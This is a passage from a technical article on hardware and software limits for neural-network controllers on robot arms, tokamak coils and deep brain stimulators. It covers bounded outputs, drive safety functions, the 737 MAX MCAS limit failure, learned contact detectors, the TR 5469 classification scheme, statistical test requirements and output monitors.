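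Padding has a similar effect. A pad with a stiffness of 25 N/mm in front of the hand's 75 N/mm gives a combined stiffness of about 19 N/mm, a quarter of the original, which halves the peak force at a given speed. The pad compresses by 5.6 mm at 140 N, so a 4 mm pad would bottom out before reaching that force and lose most of its benefit. Padding may also be insufficient unless the robot also stops after contact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) tested robots with padded covers that could also trigger a stop, and one robot could not work near people without that sensing because it would have kept moving after a collision.

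A series elastic actuator has a spring between the motor and the joint, which separates the arm from the inertia of the gearbox during an impact. The spring does not cap the torque, and it can store energy. If the 4 kg arm were blocked and its elbow had a spring of 100 N·m per radian, a 35 N·m load would store 6.1 J in the spring. That energy could accelerate the arm to 1.75 m/s if it suddenly came free. *Modeling and Application of Series Elastic Actuators for Force Control* (2009) recommends imposing maximum force limits in the joints as an added safety measure. If the controller enforces such a limit by measuring the spring's deflection, the limit fails if the sensor fails.

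### Bounded outputs and locked drive settings

Software can bound a command in the last step of the network:

u = u_max × tanh(z)

Here z is the number that the rest of the network produces, and u_max is a fixed constant, such as 35 N·m. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns any real number into one between −1 and 1, so u always lies between −35 and 35 N·m. The proof uses only this property of tanh, so it holds for every set of weights and every input, even if the network is untrained or an attacker has altered it. It no longer holds if u_max is itself trained, or if a new version of the network arrives with a different scaling factor in the same file.

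Computer arithmetic introduces two exceptions. First, if an undefined operation inside the network, such as infinity minus infinity, produces "not a number", tanh passes it on unchanged. The second can occur when the code converts the output to a whole number, as many drives require. In single precision, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 9. Multiplying by 32,768 then gives one more than the largest signed 16-bit integer, and on many systems the value wraps round to −32,768, which turns a command for full torque in one direction into full torque in the other. The code has to reject undefined values and clip the scaled value before converting it.

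A bounded output layer also does not protect against faults after the network. If software sends a 20 N·m command to a drive whose input is motor current in amperes, and each ampere produces 5 N·m at the joint, the joint receives 100 N·m. A damaged message can change the command, a lost connection can leave the drive applying the last command, and a short-circuited transistor can connect the motor to the full supply voltage.

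A current limit stored in the drive covers some of these cases. Many drives let an engineer set maximum current, speed and acceleration during commissioning and then lock the settings with a password. The drive applies the limit after it receives the command, so a limit of 7 A keeps the elbow torque to 35 N·m even if the network's computer commands 100 N·m. This only works if the drive measures the current correctly. If its sensor reads 20 per cent low, the true current can reach 8.75 A and the torque 44 N·m.

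Locked settings also change more easily than a motor does. A technician may fit a replacement drive that still has its factory settings, or a firmware update may reset the values. On some machines, the connection that carries commands can also write settings, so a fault in the controller's computer could raise a limit meant to restrict the controller. The machine should compare the stored settings with an approved record at every start, and the learned controller should not have permission to change those settings.

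### Energy builds up under a bounded force

A constant push of 20 N is well below the force limits for a hand. Over half a metre of free travel, however, it does 20 × 0.5 = 10 J of work. If all of this becomes motion, the 4 kg arm reaches

v = √(2 × 10/4) = 2.2 m/s

which is above the 1.4 m/s limit for a free hand. The arm passes that limit after only 20 cm, and the 0.26 m/s limit for a trapped hand after 7 mm. To stay below 1.4 m/s over the full half metre by limiting force alone, the designer would have to cap the push at 7.8 N. For 0.26 m/s the cap would be 0.27 N, which is probably less than the friction in the joints. A force limit therefore needs a separate limit on speed, or a mechanical stop that leaves the arm very little room to accelerate.

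Gravity adds another 20 J when a 4 kg arm falls half a metre, so an arm that falls while its motor pushes down with 20 N reaches 3.8 m/s. With no motor force, it still reaches 3.1 m/s. Stored energy can add to the total after the power supply has reached its limit or shut down. The 2.3 J in the motor drive's capacitor can accelerate the same arm from rest to 1.1 m/s if none of it is lost.

A machine can exceed its overall limit even when each actuator stays within its own. Suppose the shoulder and the elbow can each move the tool at up to 1.4 m/s. If both move it in the same direction, the tool travels at 2.8 m/s. Force also depends on posture. When an arm is nearly straight and pushes along its own length, the line of the force may pass within 5 cm of each joint axis. Joints limited to 35 N·m can then support a force of 700 N. Electrode currents can also add up. If four contacts each deliver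 2 mA and the current returns through a fifth, the fifth carries 8 mA. The designer has to calculate the worst combination for the whole machine and divide the allowance among the actuators.

### How repeated commands defeated a limit on the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX showed the danger of limiting each activation of a system but not the total of all activations. The system, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional software with no learned component. When the wing met the air at a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It was meant to give the pilots' controls the feel that certification rules require.

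During development, Boeing raised MCAS's limit on stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Indonesia's accident investigators, quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019), found that the higher limit let MCAS move the stabilizer much further than the original safety assessment had specified.

According to a review by the FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, each MCAS command moved the stabilizer by an amount that did not depend on its current position. MCAS reset whenever a pilot corrected the aircraft with the electric trim switch and then released the switch. If the sensor still indicated a steep angle, MCAS issued another command five seconds later. A limit of δ on each activation therefore allowed n activations to move the stabilizer by up to nδ, minus whatever the pilots had reversed.

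On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, a sensor with an error of about 21 degrees kept triggering MCAS. The stabilizer began the flight 6.6 degrees from its nose-down stop, so three activations of 2.5 degrees each could move it all the way there if the pilots did not reverse them. All 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had regained control by cutting power to the stabilizer motor. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the FAA found that MCAS had again acted on false data from a single sensor.

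Boeing's revised software lets MCAS activate only once per steep-angle event, and the trim switch no longer resets it. The software also stops MCAS when the stabilizer passes a set distance from a reference position, which leaves pilots enough control through the elevator, the hinged surface they move with the control column. It compares readings from two sensors and disregards both if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The position limit matters most here because it bounds the total movement regardless of how many commands the system issues or why.

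A learned controller can create the same problem by outputting changes to a target instead of the target itself. If each output can move the arm's elbow target by 0.02 radians, fifty outputs in one second can move it by a full radian. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026), a simulation study, limits both the size of each change and the running total. The network can change the current in a fusion plasma by at most 0.05 million amperes every half-second, and the total must stay between 10 and 16 million amperes. Crossing the whole range therefore takes at least a minute.

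### Voltage and current in tokamak coils

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a network in simulation, then used it to control the TCV tokamak in Switzerland. The network sent voltage commands to 19 coils 10,000 times a second. This early demonstration of learned control on a powerful machine relied largely on training to limit coil current. A simulated run ended with a large penalty when the current went too high, so the network learned to avoid such currents.

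The network applied a tanh near its input, but its final layer was linear, so any bound on the requested voltage depended on the weights. The power supplies' range still limited the voltage that reached the coils. Degrave and colleagues stated that their controllers were not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses. For a machine that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, they advised an interlock or a simpler fallback controller.

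Current can still build up under a hard voltage limit, much as speed builds up under a bounded force. At 100 V, a coil with an inductance of 10 millihenries and negligible resistance gains 1,000 A in a tenth of a second. *Praxist* (2026), which includes a simulated tokamak task, places hard limits on the size and rate of change of the voltage adjustments, but it still has to end a run when a coil exceeds its limit.

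Later controllers handle the command range in different ways. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026), the network's output lies between −1 and 1, and a fixed scaling maps it onto the permitted range of coil voltages. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) clips voltage changes faster than 20 V per millisecond. Its power module also lets each coil's current cross zero only once, a restriction the controller is trained to follow through a penalty. Unlike the clipping, which applies whatever the network has learned, the penalty is effective only if the training worked.

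Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026), in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, describe a network for the TCV tokamak that proposes coil currents and leaves the voltages to a conventional controller. They say this separates the network from the hardware with a layer where engineers can build in machine protection. On test data, the network's median error was about 18 A per coil, but the error exceeded about 105 A in 1 per cent of cases. The conventional controller can still enforce current limits in those cases.

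One experiment also revealed a drawback of protective limits. The control system began an intentional, well-controlled early shutdown by rapidly lowering the plasma current. The machine's protection system misclassified the fall as a disruption and disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption. Designers of a protective limit have to know which unusual actions the controller may need to take, especially in an emergency.

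### Amplitude ranges in brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through implanted electrodes. Adaptive devices adjust pulse strength in response to brain activity. Most existing devices use simple rules rather than neural networks, but their limits would work equally well with a learned controller. For example, the device in *Adaptive vs. Conventional Deep Brain Stimulation* updates its current every minute, between a minimum and maximum that clinicians set separately for each side of the brain. The pulse width and frequency stay fixed, so the limit on current also limits charge. With 60-microsecond pulses, a maximum of 4 mA limits the charge to 0.24 microcoulombs per phase.

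That is far below the 1.8 microcoulomb limit for a 0.06 cm² contact. Clinicians usually reach a tighter limit first, because strong stimulation causes side effects. *Unraveling the complexities of programming neural adaptive deep brain stimulation* lists involuntary movements, facial pulling, speech problems and abnormal sensations. It also explains why the minimum stimulation should be above zero. Most early research let it fall to zero, but symptoms, especially tremor, can return at low amplitudes, so switching the device off is not a safe state for these patients.

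Clinicians find the range of stimulation amplitudes by testing each patient. In *Low-Frequency Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, researchers turned stimulation off for at least 15 minutes and measured the patient's gait. They then repeated the test at amplitudes in random order, from half the usual clinical value to the highest the patient could tolerate. The minimum was a non-zero amplitude that gave acceptable benefit. The maximum was an amplitude above the clinical value that did not worsen gait, or the clinical value itself if they found no such amplitude.

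*Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, a randomised feasibility trial, used a simpler range of 0.5 to 1.0 times each patient's established clinical amplitude. Its algorithm could therefore never exceed the amplitude that the patient already received in ordinary treatment. This makes the rest of the safety case easier, because each patient has already been treated at the upper limit.

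A current range that suits one patient may be too wide for another. In *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease*, tremor returned in one of four patients as the current fell towards the minimum. That patient needed a narrow range and eventually chose constant stimulation. A narrow range limits both the harm from a bad decision and how much the adaptive algorithm can help.

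### The cost of removing capacity

Hardware limits apply all the time, even when the task needs more than they allow. If the elbow is limited to 35 N·m and holding up the arm takes 20 N·m, 15 N·m remains for work. Half a metre from the joint, this supports a load of about 3 kg, and only if the arm does not have to accelerate it. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) reviews work that found elastic joints safer but linked them to lower performance. That work also proposed splitting each joint's effort between a large and a small actuator to recover some of the lost performance.

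Some functions need a minimum amount of control authority. The FAA concluded that the 737 MAX would not meet its certification requirements without MCAS, so Boeing could not fix MCAS by reducing its range to zero. An unstable machine, such as a walking robot, can fall if its actuation is too limited.

A weaker motor also needs more distance to stop the arm. If the 4 kg arm is moving down at 1.4 m/s and only its motor can brake it, 87 N·m of torque stops it in about 3 cm. With 35 N·m it needs 13 cm, because gravity cancels more than half of the braking force. The weaker motor presses less dangerously on a trapped hand, but the arm is more likely to reach the hand in the first place unless the designer also lowers its speed or adds a separate brake.

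## Safety functions that enforce a limit, with and without machine learning

If a task needs a motor strong enough to injure someone, the designer has to rely on a safety function to limit it. Most such functions contain no machine learning, and manufacturers build many of them into the drive, the unit that supplies current to the motor. Researchers have also used neural networks to detect contact and estimate force. This can make a robot more sensitive, but it also makes the safety function much harder to verify.

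### Functions built into the motor drive

IEC 61800-5-2, the functional safety standard for variable-speed drives, defines a set of functions that a drive can offer. These are the most useful for the 4 kg arm:

| Function | Effect | Use on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off (STO) | Cuts the power that could turn the motor | Ends a push on a trapped hand |
| Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Brakes the motor, then applies safe torque off | Stops a moving arm sooner than coasting would |
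| Safe operating stop (SOS) | Holds the motor still with the power on | Keeps the arm up while somebody loads a part |
| Safely limited speed (SLS) | Prevents the motor from exceeding a set speed | Keeps the elbow below 0.52 radians per second, or 0.26 m/s half a metre away |
| Safely limited torque (SLT) | Prevents the motor from exceeding a set torque | Keeps the elbow below 35 N·m |
| Safe brake control (SBC) | Operates a separate mechanical brake | Holds the arm when the motor has no power |

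A brushless motor turns only while the drive's transistors switch in the right sequence. Safe torque off blocks the signals that switch them, so the motor stops driving the joint whatever the network commands. One short-circuited transistor cannot keep the motor turning, but if two short-circuit together, the motor can jerk by up to 180 degrees divided by its number of pole pairs. With five pole pairs and a 100:1 gearbox, the joint moves at most 0.36 degrees, which is about 3 mm at half a metre from the joint. Safe torque off does not disconnect the supply voltage, so anyone working on the wiring still needs an isolating switch.

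Many drives implement safely limited speed by monitoring the speed and triggering a stop if it exceeds the limit. The ordinary controller has to keep the speed below the limit, so a network that doesn't account for the limit will repeatedly stop the machine. Safely limited torque is less common, because the drive has to infer torque from current and needs a reliable current measurement.

### Redundant channels and reaction time

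A safety function with one sensor and one processor fails when either of them fails, so designers often use two channels. On the arm, an encoder on the motor and another on the joint could each feed a separate processor, and either processor could trigger safe torque off by itself. The processors would also compare their readings and stop the arm if the readings differed by more than a set tolerance.

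Suppose each of two channels fails dangerously once in a million hours, and a check every eight hours reveals any failed channel. If the failures are independent, both channels will be down at once about once in 125 billion hours. But if 2 per cent of failures disable both channels together, through a shared power supply or a software error, this happens once in 50 million hours. Almost all the remaining risk then comes from shared causes, and a third identical channel would hardly reduce it.

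Reaction time also limits what these functions can do. Suppose a drive reads the speed every 4 milliseconds, waits for two readings above the limit, and needs 5 milliseconds to shut off the transistors. The motor may keep pushing for 13 milliseconds after the arm exceeds the limit. In that time, a torque of 35 N·m at the elbow can increase the speed of a 4 kg mass half a metre from the joint by 0.23 m/s, ignoring gravity. To keep the arm below 0.26 m/s, the function would have to trip at 0.03 m/s, which is too slow for useful work. The earlier threshold of 0.11 m/s was based on an acceleration of only 2 m/s², so it is valid only if another function limits acceleration or torque.

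### When cutting the power is dangerous

A mechanical brake might take 50 milliseconds to close. If the drive removes torque as the brake starts to close, a horizontal arm with little friction falls 12 mm and reaches 0.49 m/s, almost twice the limit for a trapped hand. The drive should therefore hold the arm up until the brake has closed, then remove the torque. If the arm is already pressing on somebody, this delay prolongs the push, so the drive also needs to reduce its torque to no more than it needs to support the arm's weight.

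A closed brake can also keep a hand trapped, because the arm cannot move away even though the motor has stopped pushing. The person may be unable to get free without a way to release the brake by hand. A gripper that needs power to stay closed drops a raised load when the power fails, unlike one closed by a spring.

Cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall. If a 40 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 0.7 m, the fall releases about 275 J, seventy times the kinetic energy of the 4 kg arm at 1.4 m/s. The robot has to crouch, sit or reach a support before it loses power, so its legs and balance controller have to work during the emergency. The designer can still have the robot cut power to an arm that traps somebody, provided the robot can balance without using that arm.

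### Force and power limits in collaborative robots

Manufacturers of collaborative robots add safety functions that apply to the whole robot. On a Universal Robots arm, an engineer can limit force, speed, power, momentum, stopping time and stopping distance. A momentum limit of 2 kg·m/s keeps a 4 kg arm below 0.5 m/s. A power limit of 36 W allows a push of 140 N at 0.26 m/s. An arm pressing on a trapped hand without moving delivers no power, so a power limit does not reduce the force.

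Few robots measure force over their whole surface. Many estimate it with a momentum observer, which calculates how the robot's momentum should change given the motor torques, gravity and friction. The observer attributes any other change to an outside force F. With a perfect model, its estimate F̂ follows the true force with a lag:

(1/K) × dF̂/dt + F̂ = F

The gain K sets how quickly the estimate responds. At K = 50 per second, the time constant is 20 milliseconds. If the force on a trapped hand rises by 2,000 N per second, as in the earlier example, the estimate soon trails it by 2,000/50 = 40 N. Raising K to 200 cuts the gap to 10 N but lets through more sensor noise. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) explains that a high gain can cause false alarms, while a low one can delay detection or miss contacts. It addresses this by adding inertial sensors,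 which supply information that the joint encoders lack.

Errors in the model have the same effect as an outside force. If the observer underestimates friction at a joint by 5 N·m, its estimate shows a 10 N force half a metre from the joint when nobody is touching the arm. The designer has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and the robot then does not detect lighter contacts. Friction is hard to calculate because it varies with temperature, wear and load, which is the main reason to learn the robot's normal behaviour from data.

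### Contact detection with a neural network

*CoPRE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the torque each joint would have if the arm were touching nothing. A difference between this prediction and the torque estimated from motor signals suggests contact. The network receives the robot's commands up to the present but no measurements from the last three time steps. Contact may already have altered those measurements, and using them could shift the prediction along with the estimated torque and hide the contact. The method combines the differences into an equivalent force at the tool, giving less weight to noisy joints, and reports contact when three successive values of this force exceed a threshold.

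The team used an ARX L5 arm and the right arm of a Unitree G1 humanoid, neither of which has dedicated torque sensors. Each arm pushed against stacks of books 45 times at 2 to 6 cm/s. The stacks began to slide at forces of 1.5 to 5.5 N. The team compared CoPRE with another network and with a conventional physics model, and measured false alarms during varied motion without contact.

| Arm | Method | Pushes detected | Contact-free time in false alarm |
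|---|---|---|---|
| ARX L5 | CoPRE | 74.1% | 3.32% |
| ARX L5 | Other network | 0% | 14.51% |
| ARX L5 | Physics model | 0% | 0% |
| Unitree G1 | CoPRE | 82.2% | 0.86% |
| Unitree G1 | Other network | 16.3% | 1.51% |
| Unitree G1 | Physics model | 42.2% | 0.36% |

The rules for setting thresholds differed between the two arms, so only methods tested on the same arm can be compared fairly. The 95 per cent confidence interval for CoPRE on the ARX arm is wide, from 62 to 85 per cent, because there were so few pushes.

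Even the better detector raises frequent false alarms. On the ARX arm, they took up 3.32 per cent of the time, or about two minutes in every hour. A lower threshold raised detection there to 95.6 per cent, but false alarms then took up more than seven minutes an hour. On the G1, a stricter threshold cut false alarms from 0.86 to 0.14 per cent of the time, but also cut detection from 82.2 to 58.5 per cent. Frequent stops are a safety problem because operators may disable a detector that keeps interrupting their work.

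Zhu and colleagues left the detection delay for future work, but they varied the time allowed for detection. On the G1, CoPRE detected 82.2 per cent of pushes within half a second of the estimated moment of contact, 57.0 per cent within a quarter of a second, and 20.7 per cent within a tenth. Waiting for three successive samples accounts for part of the delay. The ARX arm takes a sample about every 32 milliseconds, so confirmation takes at least 64 milliseconds and can take 96 if contact begins just after a sample. On the 4 kg arm, a force rising by 2,000 N per second would grow by 128 to 192 N in that time, so it could exceed the 140 N limit before the stop begins.

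These contacts were very light, so a detector that misses one at 1.5 N would not necessarily miss a dangerous push. CoPRE detected all the pushes at 5.5 N on the G1, and contacts nearer 140 N should be easier to detect. However, the tests covered only contact through the tool or a held object, and did not include changes of payload. Zhu and colleagues also warn that during a long contact, altered measurements enter the network's input history, so the predicted torque can follow them and the evidence of contact can fade. The alarm could then switch off while the arm is still pressing on a trapped hand. A safety function built on this method would need to latch, staying in the stopped state until a person resets it.

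A designer can instead use a momentum observer to detect contact and neural networks to choose the response. *SafePR* (Mohammad, Habich et al., 2025) does this on a parallel robot, in which three legs driven from the base move a single platform. After the observer detects contact, neural networks classify it as a collision or a clamp and identify the part of the robot involved, and a particle filter estimates where on that part the contact occurred. The robot then retreats from a collision or opens its legs to release a clamp. In 72 real contacts at tool speeds of up to 1.5 m/s, the robot detected and ended each one within 25 to 275 milliseconds, with forces below the limits in ISO/TS 15066.

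In SafePR, a classification error could send the robot in a direction that tightens the clamp, but it does not prevent detection. The delays also depend on the machine. Parallel robots have low moving masses, and the one in SafePR gives way under load like a spring. If force on the 4 kg arm rose by 2,000 N per second, it would increase by 550 N in 275 milliseconds.

### Learned estimates of force and distance

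A network can also estimate the size of the outside force, so that the safety function can compare it directly with a limit such as 140 N. *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (2026) tested this on a seven-joint Franka arm. While people pushed on the arm, estimates from the new observer and two others were compared with readings from a reference force sensor. The whole control framework took less than 1 millisecond to compute on a desktop computer, which is fast enough for a 1 kHz control loop. This computing time is only part of the detection delay, which also includes sensing, filtering and stopping.

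Better sensors can make learning unnecessary. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) presents a robot leg with a torque sensor at each joint and a force sensor at its base. Because the joint sensors measure torque after the gearbox, the method needs no complex model of gearbox friction. In hardware tests, force errors stayed below 0.2 N and contact location errors within a few millimetres anywhere along the leg. For a new robot, the sensors may cost less than proving that a network works. For robots already in use, a learned estimator avoids a hardware change.

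Other functions try to prevent contact, and can do so with a barrier function, which depends on the system's state and is non-negative in the safe region. For the arm, it could be the distance to the nearest person minus a 5 cm margin. If a network estimates the distance, any overestimate makes the safe region look larger than it is. This error matters most near the boundary, where random training data may contain few examples.

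*A Physics-Informed Collision Learning Framework for Collaborative Robot Motion Generation* (2026) reports a test in which a learned distance network classified every colliding position as safe. The network was a reproduction of an existing one, PairwiseNet, trained on uniformly sampled data and tested on difficult positions near and in contact. The researchers' own network, trained with an added penalty for predicting clearance where there was contact, followed the true distances closely near the boundary. A training penalty does not bound the error at positions the tests missed, so a learned barrier needs a proven error bound before anyone can treat it as a guarantee.

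General-purpose models that interpret images and text are not yet reliable enough for this work. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), models averaged 21.5 per cent accuracy on collisions between a robot and its surroundings and 34.1 per cent on warnings of imminent ones. They did much better on contact between the robot and a person. Adding depth images did not solve the problem, because the models had no information relating the depths to the shape of the robot's body or to a contact threshold.

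### Usage levels and technology classes

Mature functional safety standards do not explain how to approve a neural network inside a safety function, and some forbid using one. TR 5469, a technical report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, gives an example of a classification scheme that first assigns a usage level according to what the AI does.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example on the arm |
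|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A network detects contact and cuts motor power |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network diagnoses wear in the brake |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system; the resulting function can make automated decisions | An AI tool generates the code that decides when to stop |
| B2 | Used only in development; no automated decisions possible | An AI tool suggests test cases |
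| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A learned controller often trips the speed limit |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A learned controller cannot alter, block or overload the safety function |

The scheme then assigns a technology class. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and engineers can identify ones that achieve the necessary safety properties. No known combination of methods is sufficient for Class III. One product can contain technology from several classes. The software library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

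At levels A1 to C, Class I technology can follow existing standards, Class II needs a tailored set of requirements, and Class III has no accepted route to approval. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning during operation. The choice of level therefore matters more than improving the network for a developer whose network is large and cannot be fully analysed.

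A learned contact detector that cuts motor power is at level A1. To argue for Class II, its developers would have to specify properties such as the lightest force it must detect, the longest delay allowed and the payloads it must handle, and then find methods to verify each one. The evidence in *CoPRE* would not be enough to support that argument, because the detector's delay and its response to new payloads are still unknown.

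Level C fits a learned controller that sits outside the safety function but changes how often the function has to act. TR 5469 gives this effect on the demand rate as an example. Suppose a conventional speed function fails to respond to one breach in 100,000. If the network exceeds the limit once a week, the function will fail about once in 1,900 years. If a retrained network exceeds it ten times an hour, the same function will fail once every 14 months of continuous running. Emergency stops also wear out the brake, and at ten stops an hour, a brake rated for 10,000 stops would last only six weeks.

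A controller reaches level D only if the designer eliminates this kind of influence. The controller must run on a separate computer without permission to change the safety settings, but it could still trip the speed limit ten times an hour. After three stops in an hour, the safety circuit could keep the arm off for the rest of that hour. The controller could then cause no more than three stops an hour, and the designer could choose a brake and an inspection schedule for that rate. It is uncertain whether an assessor would accept this as level D, because TR 5469 requires "sufficient" segregation and behaviour control without giving a numerical test.

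### Objections to the classification

Steimers and Bömer criticised a draft of the scheme in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. They objected that the usage levels take no account of the actual risk from the whole system and its application. A contact detector on a toy arm and one on a machine that lifts car bodies would both be at level A1.

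TR 5469 partly avoids this objection because the safety a system must achieve does not depend on whether it uses AI. The designer sets an integrity level from the hazard, and the usage level describes AI's part in meeting it. The lifting machine would therefore need stronger evidence than the toy. The scheme is misleading only if someone uses the usage level alone as a measure of risk.

Steimers and Bömer's objection to the technology classes is harder to answer. The classes depend on whether a technology can comply with existing or future safety standards, not on the technology's own features, yet the report exists because those standards do not address AI adequately. Steimers and Bömer suggested using the risk factors listed elsewhere in the report, such as transparency and the complexity of the environment. According to a note in the published version, these factors are highly relevant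 to the classification, but the definitions of the three classes still do not use them. Two assessors could therefore put the same network in different classes because one knows of a verification method that the other does not.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469's description of an AI system does not fit a learned controller. TR 5469 separates a model, which holds knowledge, from an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. It treats the algorithm much like a software library, with no safety role of its own. Ladkin compares this with the adaptive flight controllers that NASA tested on a modified F-15 fighter, in which a neural network helped determine the commands to the aircraft's control surfaces. The network's output was an action, and a wrong action could cause harm directly.

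The mismatch depends on what "model" and "algorithm" refer to. Ladkin takes the model to be the system's picture of the vehicle and its surroundings, and the algorithm to be the controller. The description fits better if the model is the trained network and the algorithm is the code that runs it. Ladkin also acknowledges that prediction is only one of the outputs the report allows. He concludes that any safety function that protects against wrong commands has to act between the controller and the actuators, and this conclusion does not depend on how the terms are read. On the 4 kg arm, a conventional torque limit in the drive acts at this point.

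### Three million hours without a failure

Engineers can estimate how often a conventional safety function will fail from data on its components, and they can check its software against a specification. A trained network has no complete specification of this kind, so its developers depend much more on tests. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is

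P = e^(−λt)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, the upper limit for PL d, the test has to be long enough that a system failing at that rate would pass only 5 per cent of the time:

t = ln(20)/λ = 3.0/0.000001 = 3.0 million hours

One arm would have to run day and night for about 340 years. A thousand arms could finish in four months, but a single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours. After retraining, evidence about the old network may also not apply to the new one. If the manufacturer retrains every month, a thousand arms collect only 720,000 hours on each version, which can support a claim of about four failures per million hours at best.

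The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every dangerous failure, and that the test hours resemble later use. Hours in which nobody touches the arm provide almost no evidence about a contact detector, so developers can save most of the time by counting test contacts instead of hours. If people come into dangerous contact with the arm once every 100 hours, the detector can miss one contact in 10,000 and still fail dangerously only once per million hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 test contacts without a miss. A rig that pushes a dummy hand against the arm every ten seconds can complete them in three and a half days.

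Published experiments are much smaller. After n successful trials, the highest miss rate still consistent with the results at 95 per cent confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 72 contacts in *SafePR*, p is about 4 per cent, and for CoPRE's nine pushes at 5.5 N on the G1, it is 28 per cent. Testing several trained versions of the network on the same nine pushes does not add physical trials.

The rig's 30,000 contacts must also resemble people's actual contacts with the arm. TR 5469 makes the same assumption about test data in general, and suggests including rare but serious events more often than they occur in practice. For the arm, this would mean many tests with thick gloves, awkward postures and unusual loads. 30,000 successful tests with bare hands would not show that the detector can detect contact through a padded sleeve, and three days on a rig would not reveal parts that fail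 after years of wear. Ladkin describes statistical evaluation of safety-related software as controversial.

Using two detectors can reduce the testing needed for each. If each misses one contact in 100 and their misses are independent, they will both miss the same contact one time in 10,000, and about 300 successful tests of each detector would support its one-in-100 rate. But if the second detector misses a tenth of the contacts that the first one misses, the combined rate is one in 1,000. TR 5469 recommends making redundant AI systems different from one another by using separate teams, training data, sensors or hardware. The developers still have to show that the remaining overlap is small, which can require as much testing as showing that a single detector misses only one contact in 10,000.

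The designer can also rely less on the network. If a conventional torque limit already keeps the force on a trapped hand below 140 N, a learned detector could stop the arm at 10 N to make contact more comfortable. A contact that the detector missed would then be unpleasant but not dangerous. TR 5469 assigns level C to AI that only provides extra risk reduction, as long as its failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. If a weaker motor reduces the required integrity level from PL d to PL c, the permitted failure rate rises to three per million hours and the failure-free test shortens to one million hours.

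### The specification that will follow TR 5469

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The project began as a single document and now has three parts. ISS's earlier project record shows the ISO code for a deleted project in May 2024. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. The requirements cover AI inside a safety function, conventional functions that protect a system containing AI, and AI tools that help develop safety functions. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects, including how security threats can affect safety. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together.

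Part 3 of TS 22440 contains worked examples, and its committee draft closed for comment in April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project record from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). In October 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* still described TS 22440 as a committee draft under development, and used the levels and classes from TR 5469 in the meantime.

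## Monitors that clip, reject or replace commands

An output monitor can pass the network's command on to the drive, change it, or discard it and send another. Robot software often lacks even a simple monitor. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, found that the deployment script for OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, sends raw outputs to the motors without checking that they are within bounds. The basic checks take a few lines of code, but their order matters, and so does the choice of replacement command.

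### Five checks and their order

UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide to running learned policies on real robots, lists the checks to place between the policy and the motor driver. The table applies five of them to the elbow of the 4 kg arm, with a torque limit of 35 N·m and a network that sends 50 commands a second. The other numbers are illustrative.

| Check | Rule for the elbow | Fault it catches |
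|---|---|---|
| Valid number | The command is a finite number in the expected format | "Not a number", infinity, a missing value |
| Range | −35 to 35 N·m | A command that is too large |
| Change per command | At most 5 N·m from one command to the next | A sudden jump |
| Rate of change | At most 250 N·m per second, by the clock | Several commands arriving at once |
| Timeout | A new command at least every 60 milliseconds | A crashed network or a broken connection |

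The check for a valid number has to come before clipping, because clipping can turn an invalid command into a dangerous one. In Python, testing whether "not a number" is larger or smaller than another value always returns false. The expression max(−35, min(35, desired)) therefore returns 35 when the desired torque is "not a number", and the elbow receives full torque. If the programmer writes min(desired, 35) instead, the result is −35, which is full torque in the other direction.

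A limit of 5 N·m per command is equivalent to a rate limit of 250 N·m per second when commands arrive at regular intervals, fifty times a second, but the two limits differ when commands arrive irregularly. If ten delayed commands arrive within 2 milliseconds, the limit per command would let the torque change by 50 N·m, but the rate limit allows only 0.5 N·m. After a gap of 200 milliseconds, the rate limit would allow a jump of 50 N·m, but the limit per command allows only 5 N·m.

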